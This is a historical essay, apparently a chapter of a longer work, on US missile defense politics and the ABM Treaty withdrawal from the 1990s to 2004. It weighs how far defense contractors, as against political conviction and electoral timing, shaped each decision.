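By then, SDIO's director was Henry Cooper, a former arms control negotiator. In *Congressional Misperceptions and the SDI Battle of the Budget*, Cooper (1992) blamed a fading sense of urgency after the Gulf War. The director of central intelligence had testified that a new missile threat to the continental United States was unlikely within ten years. Cooper also attacked a Congressional Budget Office (CBO) report that concluded SDIO could meet its schedule for the first site with about half the money. He was defending his own budget, and the schedule he gave in the speech weakens his case. Even with full funding, he expected the first regular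 site in 2002 or 2003, with prototypes perhaps available in 1997 or 1998, so the 1996 date in the act had never been realistic.

The retreat fits poorly with the theory that the people who profit from weapons programs protect them. Contractors had a prospect of building a national defense for the first time since Safeguard, and Congress had set a date for it. Yet the Armed Services Committee, where their influence should have been strongest, delayed the project by six years. The industry did get some missile defense work that September, when the Pentagon awarded Lockheed's team the THAAD contract.

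Cooper also thought the cuts were badly timed because he believed an agreement to modify the treaty might be close. In January 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, had called for a joint global defense, and by summer American and Russian officials were discussing one. As a supporter of the program, Cooper had reason to be hopeful, and the talks had not produced an amendment when Bush lost the election that November.

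### How missile defense got into the Contract with America

The Clinton administration's shift to theater defense in 1993 met little resistance. *National Review*, a conservative magazine, complained about the Republicans' silence. A year later the party's candidates for the House promised a national missile defense in the Contract with America, the platform on which Republicans won control of Congress in November 1994. Missile defense was the only weapons program the platform named.

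Hartung and colleagues trace the promise to Frank Gaffney, a former Reagan administration official who ran the Center for Security Policy in Washington. Gaffney persuaded Newt Gingrich and Dick Armey, two of the party's leaders in the House, to include it. Contractors, members of Congress, retired officers and staff from other think tanks met at his center to plan how to promote missile defense.

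Corporations, including Boeing, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and TRW, provided about a quarter of the center's income. Its advisory board included Charles Kupperman and Bruce Jackson of Lockheed Martin and James Roche of Northrop Grumman. The board also included the physicist Edward Teller and serving members of Congress such as Curt Weldon and Senator Jon Kyl of Arizona.

This is the most direct connection between contractors and deployment legislation in the treaty's history. Companies helped pay for a campaign and took part in planning it, but three-quarters of the money came from elsewhere, and several of the advisers had supported missile defense for years. Musgrave argues in *The Strange Rebirth of Missile Defense* that Gaffney did not have to overcome much resistance from Gingrich and that most Republican leaders were already sympathetic.

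Musgrave argues that missile defense revived because conservative activists kept the idea alive and Republican leaders saw that they could use it against Clinton. In April 1995 Gingrich told a conservative audience that the party should present the issue as a choice between people who would protect American lives and people who were "willing to let you die." Musgrave's best evidence is that the Heritage Foundation wrote about North Korea's nuclear program in 1993 and 1994 without mentioning missile defense, then prescribed it for nearly every security problem after the 1994 election. The contractors' interests had not changed in between, so they cannot explain the difference by themselves.

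This argument explains timing better than origins. Musgrave relied mostly on articles, speeches and press reports, which seldom reveal private lobbying. Contractors may also have provided steady support that politicians used only when it suited them.

### The 1995 mandate and Clinton's veto

The new majority had trouble keeping its promise. In February 1995 the House voted 218 to 212 for a Democratic amendment that ranked national missile defense below theater defense and the readiness of ordinary forces. By Musgrave's account, two dozen Republicans supported it. One of them, Budget Committee chairman John Kasich, later said he had voted for it by mistake.

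Republicans did better with the annual defense bill. In June the House rejected an attempt to move $628 million from national missile defense to housing allowances for soldiers. In the Senate, according to the Congressional Record, Byron Dorgan tried to remove $300 million that the Armed Services Committee had added for a system he said the secretary of defense did not want. Dorgan was a Democrat from North Dakota, which had the one site permitted under the ABM Treaty.

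Some senators who favored a limited defense thought the committee's bill would cause unnecessary arms control and constitutional problems. Nunn, Warner, Levin and William Cohen, two from each party, sponsored an amendment to change the bill's missile defense policy. The final bill still required the Pentagon to deploy a defense of all fifty states by 2003.

Clinton vetoed the bill on December 28. In *Message to the House of Representatives Returning Without Approval the National Defense*, Clinton (1995) objected that the bill would waste tens of billions of dollars on a threat that intelligence agencies did not foresee in the coming decade. A defense of all fifty states would probably need several sites, which the treaty did not allow. He warned that this "collision course" with the treaty could make Russia stop carrying out START I and refuse to ratify START II, the two agreements to reduce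 long-range nuclear weapons. The bill probably did not require withdrawal from the treaty, although Gallagher writes that it did. Clinton described only a likely conflict, and he would hardly have left out a requirement to withdraw.

In vetoing the bill, Clinton objected to the missile defense mandate, to limits on military operations abroad, and to a provision assigning particular submarines to particular shipyards. The submarine provision is an obvious case of Congress directing work to chosen places. The missile defense mandate, as Clinton described it, set a date and an area to protect but did not name a company or a factory.

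Congress did not override Clinton's veto. On February 10, Clinton (1996) confirmed in *Statement on Signing the National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1996* that Congress had deleted the deadline.

### A bill for the 1996 election

Bob Dole, the Senate majority leader and soon to be the Republican presidential candidate, brought the 2003 deadline back in the Defend America Act. The bill described a defense against limited attacks that would grow into a layered defense against larger ones, according to Voteview's *104th Congress > Senate > Vote 770* (1996). The House Committee on National Security approved a companion bill in May. In its report, *Defend America Act of 1996* (1996), the committee justified the bill by citing the spread of ballistic missiles and weapons of mass destruction.

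House Republican leaders withdrew the bill because of its cost. Its sponsors had spoken of $5 billion, but the CBO estimated that the system could cost as much as $60 billion, and Republicans who had come to Washington to balance the budget balked. Part of the gap between the two figures may reflect the additional layers that the legislation called for. If contractors had been the main force behind the bill, a higher price should have made the project more attractive, since they would have received more revenue from it.

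Senate Democrats blocked Dole's version. On June 3, OMB's *Statement of Administration Policy* (1996) promised a veto. The next day, the motion to end debate failed 53 to 46, seven votes short of the 60 it needed. Opponents cited a secret intelligence estimate, parts of which had become public. It concluded that within fifteen years no additional country would acquire a missile able to reach "the contiguous 48 states." Supporters of missile defense attacked the estimate for leaving out Alaska and Hawaii.

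Jesse Helms, the North Carolina Republican who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, made the supporters' case in the Congressional Record's *Defend America Act of 1996* (1996). He wanted the government to start immediately on what he called an eight-year task of building a defense against chemical, biological and nuclear missiles. Jarvis identified seven states with a large stake in the work, but they did not include Helms's North Carolina, Dole's Kansas or Mississippi, whose senator Thad Cochran sponsored the later bills. Three of the Senate's most important advocates of deployment therefore had no obvious local reason to support it, and Helms's distrust of treaties is easy to document.

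Public demand does not explain their effort either. During Bob Dole's 1996 presidential campaign, a conservative polling group interviewed twelve people in a Detroit suburb who refused to believe that the country had no missile defense. One had seen such a defense in the movies, and others remembered the Patriot missiles from the Gulf War. By October, Dole had almost stopped mentioning missile defense.

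Clinton had meanwhile made a concession that outlasted the campaign, a "three-plus-three" plan under which the Pentagon would develop a national missile defense for three years, after which the president could order it deployed within another three. Gallagher believes that Clinton and congressional Democrats did this to protect themselves from Dole, because neither the threat nor the technology had changed much.

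The plan gave the largest contractors a program with a set date for deciding on deployment. In 1998 the Pentagon chose Boeing to integrate the system. Raytheon built the device that would collide with a warhead, TRW handled battle management and communications, and Lockheed Martin supplied a booster for the tests. These four companies received about 60 percent of missile defense contracts in fiscal 1998 and 1999, according to Paldy (2000), in *Seventh ISODARCO-Beijing Seminar on Arms Control*. The president's attempt to neutralize an election issue thus enlarged the group that would benefit from deployment, much as Pierson's theory of policy feedback predicts.

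### The Rumsfeld Commission

Supporters had lost in 1996 partly because intelligence agencies did not see a threat. Weldon's amendment to that year's defense bill created an outside commission to reassess it. Republican appointees outnumbered Democratic ones two to one. The chairman, Donald Rumsfeld, was a former secretary of defense and a known advocate of missile defense who had donated to Gaffney's center.

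The commission reported on July 15, 1998, that North Korea and Iran could each build a missile able to reach the United States within about five years of deciding to do so, and that Americans might have little or no warning. The intelligence agencies had expected it to take ten to fifteen years. The estimates differed largely because the agencies had estimated what was likely, while the commission examined what a determined government could do if it bought foreign help, skipped most testing and accepted a crude weapon.

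Hartung and colleagues trace the five-year figure to a briefing in which two Lockheed Martin engineers described how a country with Scud technology could build an intercontinental missile. Lockheed Martin would profit if Congress believed the threat was close, so the commission should have been careful with the company's advice. The Council on Economic Priorities had raised the same kind of objection to SDI's feasibility studies. However, few people outside companies like Lockheed Martin know how to build a long-range missile.

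The briefing was probably not decisive. The commission had access to the same secret intelligence as the agencies and heard from many other people. All nine members signed the report, including Richard Garwin, the physicist who had argued against Sentinel thirty years earlier and remained a critic of national missile defense. Garwin could accept that North Korea might build a missile quickly and still doubt that the planned interceptors would stop it. The commission had judged only the threat, but Gingrich and other Republicans used its findings to argue for deployment.

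On August 31, six weeks after the report appeared, North Korea fired a three-stage Taepo Dong 1 rocket over Japan. North Korea said it was trying to put a satellite into orbit. The attempt failed, but the rocket's third stage surprised American analysts, and the launch greatly improved the commission's reputation.

The launch had surprisingly little immediate effect on Congress. In May, Democrats had blocked a bill from Cochran that set out, in one sentence, a policy of deploying a missile defense as soon as technology allowed. Republicans brought the bill back within days of the launch. According to Musgrave, Senate Democrats voted exactly as they had before, and it failed again.

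### The National Missile Defense Act of 1999

The Clinton administration acted before Congress did, agreeing in October 1998 to a modest increase in funding. In January 1999 Secretary of Defense William Cohen announced that he would ask for more. As a Republican senator, Cohen had voted in 1987 to hold SDI to the narrow reading of the ABM Treaty. With their own president now funding missile defense, Democrats in Congress had less reason to keep blocking a bill with the same aim.

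When the Senate took up Cochran's bill again in March, Clinton dropped his threat to veto it in exchange for two additions. One made funding subject to Congress's usual annual decisions, and the other committed the United States to seek further negotiated cuts in Russian nuclear forces. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate Votes to Deploy a ‘Star Wars’ Missile Defense* (1999) reported a preliminary vote of 99 to 0 for the amended bill. The Senate passed it the next day, March 17, by 97 to 3.

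The House passed its own version on March 18 by 317 to 105, after Rumsfeld had given about 250 members a 90-minute briefing. The House committee that handled the bill warned in its report that missile threats from North Korea or Iran might emerge sooner than intelligence agencies expected. The two chambers agreed on the Senate's wording in May, and Clinton signed the bill in July. Musgrave found only one House Republican who opposed it in May, Vernon Ehlers of Michigan, a physicist who thought the system would be expensive and ineffective.

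The *National Missile Defense Act of 1999* made it national policy to deploy an effective defense of American territory against limited attack "as soon as is technologically possible." Unlike the vetoed bill of 1995, it set no date for deployment, and unlike the 1991 act, it did not require the first site to comply with the ABM Treaty.

Many Democrats thought they had given up little. Gallagher reports that they wanted to spare Clinton from having to veto a stronger bill just before the 2000 election, and that they considered the policy "meaningless" because leaving the treaty would obstruct the arms reductions that the same law called for. They could also still cut the program's funding. But supporters of missile defense later cited the lopsided vote as proof of a national consensus. The debate in Congress shifted from whether to deploy a defense to when to deploy it and what kind to build.

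Musgrave suggests that Clinton changed his position because of the scandal over suspected Chinese espionage at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. That can only be part of the explanation, because the scandal became a major story in March 1999, months after the administration had begun to change its position. The commission's report, North Korea's launch and the coming election also pushed the administration toward the change, and the order of events does not show how much each one mattered.

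Missile defense companies also spent about $35 million on lobbying in 1997 and 1998, according to Paldy, although firms of that size lobby on many subjects at once. The Senate vote of 97 to 3 cannot be used to test whether the money mattered, because senators with no missile defense work in their states voted the same way as those with a great deal.

### The agreements of 1997

While Congress debated deployment, Clinton's negotiators were trying to update the treaty. The Soviet Union, one of its two parties, had dissolved in December 1991, and many conservatives argued that the treaty had therefore lapsed. The rise of theater defenses also made it urgent to define "strategic" missiles, a term Article VI left undefined.

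On September 26, 1997, in New York, the United States signed agreements on both problems with Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. One named the four former Soviet republics as the Soviet Union's successors under the treaty. The others separated theater defenses from ABM systems by limiting the targets that either side could use in tests. A target missile could not fly faster than 5 kilometers per second or farther than 3,500 kilometers. A warhead from an intercontinental missile arrives at about 7 kilometers per second, so even the fastest permitted target was about 2 kilometers per second slower than the warheads an ABM system would have to stop.

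The parties also agreed that a system with interceptors no faster than 3 kilometers per second, such as THAAD, was lawful as long as its tests stayed within the target limits. The same limits applied to faster interceptors, but each government would have to judge for itself whether those systems complied with the treaty. The agreements banned theater defense interceptors in space. For one part of the treaty, they adopted the kind of measurable thresholds that American and Soviet scientists had proposed ten years earlier.

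By Gallagher's account, the Senate had already required Clinton to submit the ABM agreements for approval. In May 1997, when the Senate considered changes to the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), an unrelated agreement on tanks, artillery and other non-nuclear weapons, opponents of the ABM Treaty made this requirement a condition of its consent. The administration wanted the CFE changes and accepted the condition.

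Approval would take two-thirds of the Senate, so 34 senators could defeat the agreements. Helms hoped they would, because he thought a defeat would bring down the whole ABM Treaty and "toss it into the dustbin of history." Clinton never submitted the agreements, and they never took effect. In 1997 the treaty's opponents had used the same device to stop him from repairing it that Democrats used in 1988, when they put a condition on the INF Treaty to stop a president from loosening the ABM Treaty.

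START II, which the Senate had approved in January 1996, never took effect because Russia made its entry into force depend on the 1997 agreements. The treaty would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads and eliminated Russia's heavy missiles, the successors of the SS-9s that had alarmed Henry Jackson in 1969. By opposing the 1997 agreements, senators who wanted a missile defense helped preserve the missiles that would be hardest to defend against.

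It is hard to see how this outcome served any contractor. Lockheed Martin could have expected to benefit somewhat from an agreement that declared THAAD lawful. Companies hoping to build a national missile defense might have wanted the treaty to collapse, but Gallagher attributes the maneuver to a few Republicans who objected on principle to negotiated limits on American forces.

### Clinton's decision in September 2000

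The three-plus-three plan required Clinton to decide by 2000 whether to deploy a missile defense. The administration had designed a system of 100 interceptors, to begin in Alaska, with an advanced radar on Shemya Island at the western end of the Aleutians. The treaty did not allow an ABM site there, so even this small system would require an amendment or withdrawal.

Paldy suspects that Alaska's powerful Republican senators influenced the choice of location, because nobody wanted to propose a system that left Alaska unprotected. They may have, but the 1999 law called for a defense of American territory, and Alaska is the part of the mainland closest to North Korea. A site there was also better placed to counter the threat than one in North Dakota.

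In July the Senate considered an amendment by Richard Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, to require realistic tests against decoys and other countermeasures. It failed 48 to 52. Every Democrat supported it, along with three Republicans from Maine and Vermont, according to AIP's *In Retrospect* (2000). The vote split almost entirely by party, although the Senate had endorsed deployment with near unanimity sixteen months earlier.

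Clinton had set four criteria: the threat, the cost, the technology and the effect on overall national security, including arms control. On September 1 he announced that he would not begin deployment. He accepted that the threat was real, and Gallagher reports that he found $25 billion affordable while the budget was in surplus. But two of the first three interception tests had failed, and the system had not been shown to work against countermeasures. Clinton also judged that the damage to arms control would outweigh the benefit of a few unproven interceptors. Poll respondents agreed with him by 58 percent to 30.

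Clinton left the choice about deployment, and with it the treaty, to his successor, even though Boeing and the other contractors had a system ready for approval, a law that favored it and a budget surplus to pay for it. The contractors kept their development work. Congress had already provided $135 million that summer to reduce the program's technical risks, according to the Congressional Research Service (2001).

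## How the United States left the treaty in 2001 and 2002

George W. Bush inherited the decision that Clinton had put off. As a candidate in September 2000, Bush promised to offer Russia "the necessary amendments" to the ABM Treaty so that the two countries could keep it. On December 13, 2001, he gave the six months' notice of withdrawal that Article XV required. The Arms Control Association, which supported the treaty, held a press conference that day and published the transcript as *ABM Treaty Withdrawal*. The group's director, Daryl Kimball, recalled Bush's promise and complained that Bush's officials had since refused even to consider amendments.

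### The White House takes charge

Several of the officials who prepared the withdrawal described it at a Heritage Foundation event in June 2012. *The 10th Anniversary of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Withdrawal* (Haislmaier and Holmes, 2013) contains their talks. The speakers had come to celebrate the withdrawal, and none of them had wanted to keep the treaty, so their memories are most useful where they admit that they might have lost the argument.

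Robert Joseph led the effort from the National Security Council staff, which coordinates foreign and defense policy for the president. Within days of Bush's inauguration, the White House sent new talking points to every department and embassy. American diplomats who had long called the treaty the cornerstone of strategic stability were now to call it a relic of the Cold War. By mid-February Bush had signed a directive, "Transforming Deterrence," that made defending the country against a small missile attack central to American strategy.

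Joseph wanted to move before the departments could organize resistance. He expected resistance from the State Department, but he also recalled that the uniformed military, up to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had come to accept the treaty, perhaps because missile defense would compete with other weapons for money. The theory that programs create their own supporters tends not to account for the way a large program can give the services outside it a reason to oppose it.

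### Whether to amend the treaty

The February directive left the treaty's future open. In a speech that May, Bush said the United States had to "move beyond" it. John Rood, who had just joined Joseph's staff, asked him what this meant, and Joseph replied that they still had to define it. The phrase could cover amendments, a phased withdrawal or a complete one.

Secretary of State Colin Powell wanted to change as little as possible. He proposed continuing to test under the treaty until a particular activity conflicted with the treaty's limits, then reaching an understanding with Russia about that activity. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, seemed open to this and asked for a paper on the amendments the program would need.

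Rood wrote the paper, going through the treaty article by article, and found that he could meet the program's needs by changing a few words. Article I, which prohibited a defense of the national territory, would now permit one. Articles VI and IX, which banned upgrading other systems and sharing the technology with allies, would now permit both. The amended treaty would mean the opposite of the original. Rood says that this persuaded Rice, and that to his knowledge she never spoke of amendments again.

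The paper showed that no amendment could remove all the treaty's main limits and leave a treaty worth having, but not that Russia would have refused a single change, such as permission for the 100 interceptors that Clinton's officials had planned for Alaska. Rood had a better argument against seeking a single change. Clinton had offered Moscow a plan to amend the treaty in three phases, which Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld compared to cutting off a dog's tail an inch at a time. The Russians saw little point in agreeing to a first change that would only bring requests for more.

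Some conservatives still held that the treaty had lapsed with the Soviet Union, which would have left Bush nothing to withdraw from. Douglas Feith, a former Reagan official, had made this case as a private lawyer and sued the Clinton administration on behalf of about forty members of Congress. The court declined to rule until Congress and the administration had tried harder to settle the matter themselves. Stephen Rademaker, then a lawyer for the House committee on foreign affairs, worked on letters asking Clinton who the other party to the treaty was. After six months, Clinton replied that the question was unsettled. A later reply said that Russia was clearly a party and that Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan might be. The committee then asked whether Ukraine could put 100 interceptors around its own capital, and Clinton never answered.

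Feith became the Pentagon's under secretary for policy in July 2001. Rumsfeld soon told him that Bush would treat the treaty as in force and withdraw under its terms. Rademaker thinks the legal confusion still made withdrawal easier, but it can only have helped a little, since Bush's method did not depend on it.

### The radar test and the silos in Alaska

Gallagher reports that Rumsfeld told Congress planned tests would reach the treaty's limits "in months, not years." Two plans made a conflict with the treaty seem that close. The Navy planned to track a long-range target with an Aegis ship's SPY radar during an interception test, although the treaty banned tests of sea-based components. The Pentagon also planned to build five interceptor silos at Fort Greely, Alaska, as part of what it called a "test bed."

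Lisbeth Gronlund of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of missile defense, disputed both reasons at the press conference on December 13. She said the Pentagon already knew what the radar could do, because its own 1998 study had concluded that the radar could not detect and track long-range warheads from far enough away. Engineers had designed it to follow aircraft, which are larger and closer. The Pentagon admitted that it could not fire test interceptors from Fort Greely, because the site was inland and launches would be unsafe. Officials replied that they wanted to learn how Arctic cold affected the interceptors' fuel. Gronlund answered that nobody needed five silos for that, and that an agency worried about the fuel should not build the silos first.

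The Pentagon also said that the silos could serve as an emergency defense by 2004. The treaty permitted additional test sites, but not a working defense in Alaska. When asked in July 2001 whether planning to use a test site in an emergency would make it illegal, Deputy Secretary of Defense Paul Wolfowitz said that it would take "a great deal of legal argument" to decide, according to the Arms Control Association.

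Former officials testified that the treaty did not restrict the next logical tests, and the record of the following year supports them. *Missile Defense Post-ABM Treaty*, Boese's assessment for the Arms Control Association's magazine, reports that the Pentagon had conducted two interception tests free of the treaty's limits by mid-2003. The Aegis radar observed both tests, but the Pentagon did not use its data to guide the interceptor. The interceptor still lacked its final booster rocket, a problem the treaty had not caused.

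The treaty was a real obstacle to deployment, however. To have working interceptors in Alaska by 2004, Bush had to start building the silos in the summer of 2002. Giving notice in December 2001 would free him to start in June. This schedule explains the date of the withdrawal much better than the radar test does. Gronlund pointed out that 2004 was also the year of the next presidential election.

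### Congress before and after September 11

Democrats controlled the Senate by the summer of 2001, and Carl Levin, who had helped hold SDI to the narrow reading in 1987, chaired the Armed Services Committee. In early September the committee voted to bar spending on tests that violated the treaty unless Congress approved them. This restriction was stronger than the Levin–Nunn provision of 1987 because it would have applied even if Bush withdrew from the treaty, so withdrawal alone would not have freed money for the tests. Democrats in both houses also proposed moving large sums from missile defense to other military programs.

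The restriction faced a Republican House and a likely veto, so it might never have become law. After the attacks of September 11, Democrats removed it to show national unity and speed the passage of defense spending. They intended to raise their objections again when politics returned to normal, but Bush announced the withdrawal first. Gallagher describes Democratic senators as "infuriated" that Bush had not consulted them, but unwilling to challenge a popular president during the war in Afghanistan.

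The administration already wanted to leave the treaty before the September 11 attacks, which came seven months after Joseph's directive. In the two months before the attacks, five members of Bush's cabinet went to Moscow to persuade Russian leaders to give up the treaty, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2004). Critics argued that the hijackers' use of airliners made missile defense less urgent. But the attacks ended the only organized opposition in Congress, and Bush later cited them as proof that the treaty belonged to another era.

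### The talks with Russia

On September 11, Feith was in Moscow with J. D. Crouch, another senior Pentagon official, to discuss cooperation on missile defense. The talks continued that fall, and Powell used them to try one last time to save the treaty. He persuaded colleagues to have Joseph, Crouch and John Bolton of the State Department describe the planned tests to General Yuri Baluyevsky, the deputy chief of the Russian general staff. If Russia accepted that the tests were lawful, the treaty could survive for the time being.

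Baluyevsky said that the activities would clearly violate the treaty, which Russia expected the United States to obey while it remained a party. Rood calls the meeting a close call. A more flexible answer would have strengthened Powell, and Baluyevsky's insistence on the treaty's terms helped the Americans who wanted to leave it. But Powell had to rely on briefers who wanted the treaty gone. Rood remarked that Baluyevsky was right and that violating the treaty was "the very point of the activity." He may have meant only that any serious defense would break the treaty, but his words also fit the critics' suspicion that officials welcomed the conflict with the treaty.

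As late as November, Powell said publicly that the United States should inform Moscow of its tests and remain in the treaty. Joseph Cirincione, an arms control specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, called the talks "phony" because, he said, Washington had never intended to compromise. Rood's account suggests that some officials never intended to compromise but others did. Powell wanted an agreement, but he did not control the directives, the talking points or the paper for Rice.

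### Why Russia did so little

President Vladimir Putin called the withdrawal mistaken but said it did not threaten Russia's security. When the withdrawal took effect in June 2002, the Russian government was nearly silent, according to *U.S. Withdraws From ABM Treaty; Global Response Muted* (Boese, 2002). Foreign Minister Igor Ivanov called it "a fait accompli." Defense Minister Sergei Ivanov described American missile defenses as "virtual" and said they required no immediate response. On June 14, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, which had never entered into force.

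Russia's threat to answer an American defense with more missiles was less convincing than the Soviet Union's had been. Its Soviet-era weapons were wearing out faster than it could afford to replace them, and Cirincione expected it to have only about 1,000 deployed strategic warheads by the end of the decade. He calculated that it could keep about 2,000 by retaining missiles with several warheads each, or 4,000 if relations deteriorated and it spent much more. Russia also had less to fear from an American defense than the Soviet Union had in 1972, because Bush was proposing a defense against only a few missiles and had not yet built any of it.

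Putin also wanted closer relations with Washington. On May 24, 2002, he and Bush signed the Moscow Treaty, which called for cutting deployed strategic warheads by about two-thirds. His restrained response to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty made it hard for American critics to keep warning that Russia would react badly.

Joseph and Rood regard the absence of an arms race as proof that the theory behind the treaty was wrong. A year after the withdrawal, Boese found no country known to have begun a buildup because of it, but he warned that such a response could take time. In March 2018 Putin presented several new nuclear weapons, designed to get past missile defenses, as Russia's answer to the American withdrawal. The speech shows that 2012 was too early to declare the critics wrong, though it does not prove them right, since a government that builds new weapons may cite an old grievance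 for convenience.

### The lawsuit

On June 11, 2002, two days before the treaty ended, 31 members of the House sued Bush, Powell and Rumsfeld. Dennis Kucinich, an Ohio Democrat, led the 30 Democrats and one independent. The Constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to consent to a treaty but does not specify who may end one. The members argued that a president needed the approval of either two-thirds of the Senate or a majority in both houses to end a treaty.

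The best-known earlier case was brought by a conservative, Barry Goldwater, who had defended Safeguard in 1969. In 1979 he sued President Carter for ending the American defense treaty with Taiwan. He won in the district court, but the Supreme Court dismissed his suit without deciding whether a president could end a treaty alone.

On December 30, 2002, six months after the United States left the treaty, Judge John Bates dismissed the lawsuit that Representative Dennis Kucinich and other members of Congress had brought over the withdrawal. He held that individual members could not sue over an injury to Congress as a whole, and that the courts should leave the dispute to the elected branches.

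In 1988 and 1997 the Senate had acted to stop presidents from reinterpreting or revising arms treaties on their own, but nobody had placed a similar condition on withdrawal. A president therefore needed less agreement from others to leave a treaty than to reinterpret or revise it.

### The appointees and their former employers

Critics of missile defense thought the industry had taken control of the decision from inside the government. The World Policy Institute's *Report Documents Domestic “Axis of Influence” Pushing Missile Defense* (2002) counted 32 major appointees who had been executives, consultants or large shareholders of weapons companies. Seventeen of them had ties to Lockheed Martin, Raytheon, Boeing or Northrop Grumman. The institute also counted 22 appointees and advisers, including some of the same people, who had been associated with the Center for Security Policy, the corporate-backed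 group that had helped put missile defense in the 1994 Republican platform. Weapons contractors had given Bush nearly five times as much as they gave his opponent, Al Gore.

These totals include many people who had nothing to do with the treaty. The table compares the background that Hartung and colleagues describe for each official with the role that participants say the official played.

| Official | Post under Bush | Earlier connection | Part in the withdrawal |
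|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Rumsfeld | Secretary of defense | Donor to the Center for Security Policy | Opposed gradual amendment |
| Douglas Feith | Under secretary of defense for policy | Chairman of the center's board; his law firm had defense clients | Talks with Russia |
| Stephen Hadley | Deputy national security adviser | Worked at Lockheed Martin's principal law firm | Not described |
| James Roche | Secretary of the Air Force | Northrop Grumman executive; adviser to the center | Not described |
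| Edward Aldridge | Under secretary of defense for acquisition | Head of the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit research firm | Not described |
| Peter Teets | Under secretary of the Air Force | Chief operating officer of Lockheed Martin | Not described |

Hadley was Rice's deputy, so he very probably took part. Most of the former executives, however, held posts buying weapons or running a military service. The officials who worked on the treaty came largely from government, law and policy institutes. According to Hartung's *The Arms Lobby*, Joseph and Hadley had both contributed to a think-tank study that influenced Bush's nuclear policy.

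The timing is also evidence against a takeover by appointees. Rood recalled that most appointees had not been nominated or confirmed in the early months, which is why Joseph's small staff had so much control. Bush had already signed the directive by the time many of the people on Hartung's list took office.

The treaty's opponents had also held their views for a long time. In his talk, Feith credited Frank Gaffney, Richard Perle and Caspar Weinberger, with whom he had worked in Reagan's Pentagon, with helping to develop the case against it. Perle's office had begun the 1985 reinterpretation of the treaty. In 2001 he returned as chairman of the Defense Policy Board, which advises the secretary of defense. The Center for Public Integrity (2003) reported that he gave up the chairmanship in March 2003 amid allegations of conflicts of interest, and that eight other members had ties to large Pentagon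 contractors. Conviction and business interests therefore sometimes overlapped, but Perle and his colleagues had been attacking the treaty for at least sixteen years, including periods when missile defense was a poor business prospect.

Some officials later went to work for companies that gained from their decision. By 2012 Rood was a vice president at Raytheon, and Mira Ricardel, a Pentagon official who had been in Moscow with Feith on September 11, held a similar post at Boeing. Aldridge had joined Lockheed Martin's board when he left the government. Jobs taken years later are weak evidence of what the officials wanted in 2001, since companies that sell to one customer have an obvious reason to hire people who know how that customer thinks.

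Contractors stood to gain from withdrawal, but neither the participants nor Hartung and colleagues describe a company asking the White House for it. Ricardel said that officials had examined every activity in Boeing's test program for compliance with the treaty, a process she called "quite onerous." The treaty also blocked deployment of the company's system. This evidence establishes only that Boeing had a motive to seek withdrawal.

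### Jeff Sessions and Huntsville

Critics most like to quote a remark by Senator Jeff Sessions, an Alabama Republican, who called the president's announcement "a ringing endorsement of Huntsville" and of the defense firms in northern Alabama. Hartung and colleagues say he was responding to the withdrawal from the treaty, which they date to December 2002.

That date is a year too late, and Sessions was probably talking about something else. In the same statement he looked forward to working "next year" on the budget for fiscal 2004. Congress would write that budget in 2003, so he must have been speaking in 2002. On December 17 of that year, Bush announced that he would deploy interceptors, and a senator from Alabama would naturally have praised that decision as good news for Huntsville.

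Sessions told Alabama residents at a chamber of commerce lunch that missile defense work would help the state's economy, according to The Troy Messenger's *Senator:Missile work a boon*. The statement is good evidence that he valued missile defense partly for its local benefits, but it doesn't explain why Bush left the treaty. Sessions also belonged to a party whose members supported missile defense almost unanimously, whether or not they represented a center of missile work like Huntsville.

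### When the money arrived

Prime contracts for missile defense rose from $2.7 billion in fiscal 2000 to more than $6 billion in fiscal 2004. Boeing's and Lockheed Martin's contracts more than doubled during Bush's first term, and Raytheon's almost tripled. Northrop Grumman's increased fivefold, largely because it bought TRW in December 2002. Those four companies received over 77 percent of the total.

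Missile defense spending rose before the treaty ended. In 2001, Bush's first full budget request sought to raise it by 57 percent to $8.3 billion, and Congress provided most of the money. By Hartung's figures, the budget grew from $4.2 billion in fiscal 2000 to $7.7 billion in fiscal 2002 and $9.9 billion in 2005. About three-fifths of that increase came by fiscal 2002, and the treaty was in force for more than eight months of that year. The treaty had never limited spending, so the companies gained first from a president who wanted a bigger program. Withdrawal then allowed him to spend part of the money on a deployed system.

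*Congress Authorizes 2003 Missile Defense Funding* (Boese 2002) reports that Congress gave the Missile Defense Agency $7.4 billion for fiscal 2003, less than the $7.8 billion Bush had requested. Gallagher writes that Congress gave the agency more than Bush requested, but Boese's account is more specific.

Companies' expectation of contracts can influence a decision made before the contracts are awarded. But the industry had been expecting a national missile defense since at least 1991, under three presidents. Its hopes did not change much between Clinton's last year and Bush's first, so the change of president is a likelier explanation for the withdrawal.

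### A test site becomes a deployment

In the White House's *President Announces Progress in Missile Defense Capabilities* (2002), Bush said the research program had produced the first defenses. He made the announcement less than a week after an interception test failed, according to the Arms Control Association's *Bush to Deploy 'Modest' Missile Defense in 2004*. Levin objected that deploying a system before tests showed that it worked "violates common sense."

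The plan called for ten ground-based interceptors in 2004, six at Fort Greely and four in California, and ten more in Alaska in 2005. It also included ship-based and Patriot interceptors against shorter-range missiles. Boese judged the plan essentially the same as Clinton's. The treaty would have permitted the ship-based and Patriot weapons, and possibly the first silos at Fort Greely if they had remained a test site, but they did not. Lieutenant General Ronald Kadish, the head of the Missile Defense Agency, told senators in April 2003 that the Pentagon was now "fielding an initial defensive capability that we will continue to test."

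The contractors' most important contribution to the outcome may have been to keep work on the system going from Clinton's presidency into Bush's. Boeing had been assembling it since 1998 under a contract that came out of Clinton's three-plus-three plan. When Bush wanted something to deploy in his first term, he already had a design, a team and a half-tested interceptor. Without them, he might still have left the treaty but would have had much less reason to hurry.

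Rumsfeld also made the program harder to judge. He exempted the Missile Defense Agency from some of the usual reporting rules and let it work without fixed goals, schedules or cost estimates. The agency could keep secret whether a test included decoys. Boeing and more than 300 subcontractors had the first interceptors in place by late 2004. That December, the first test in two years failed. A year later, the agency's director would say publicly only that the chance of stopping a missile was "better than zero."

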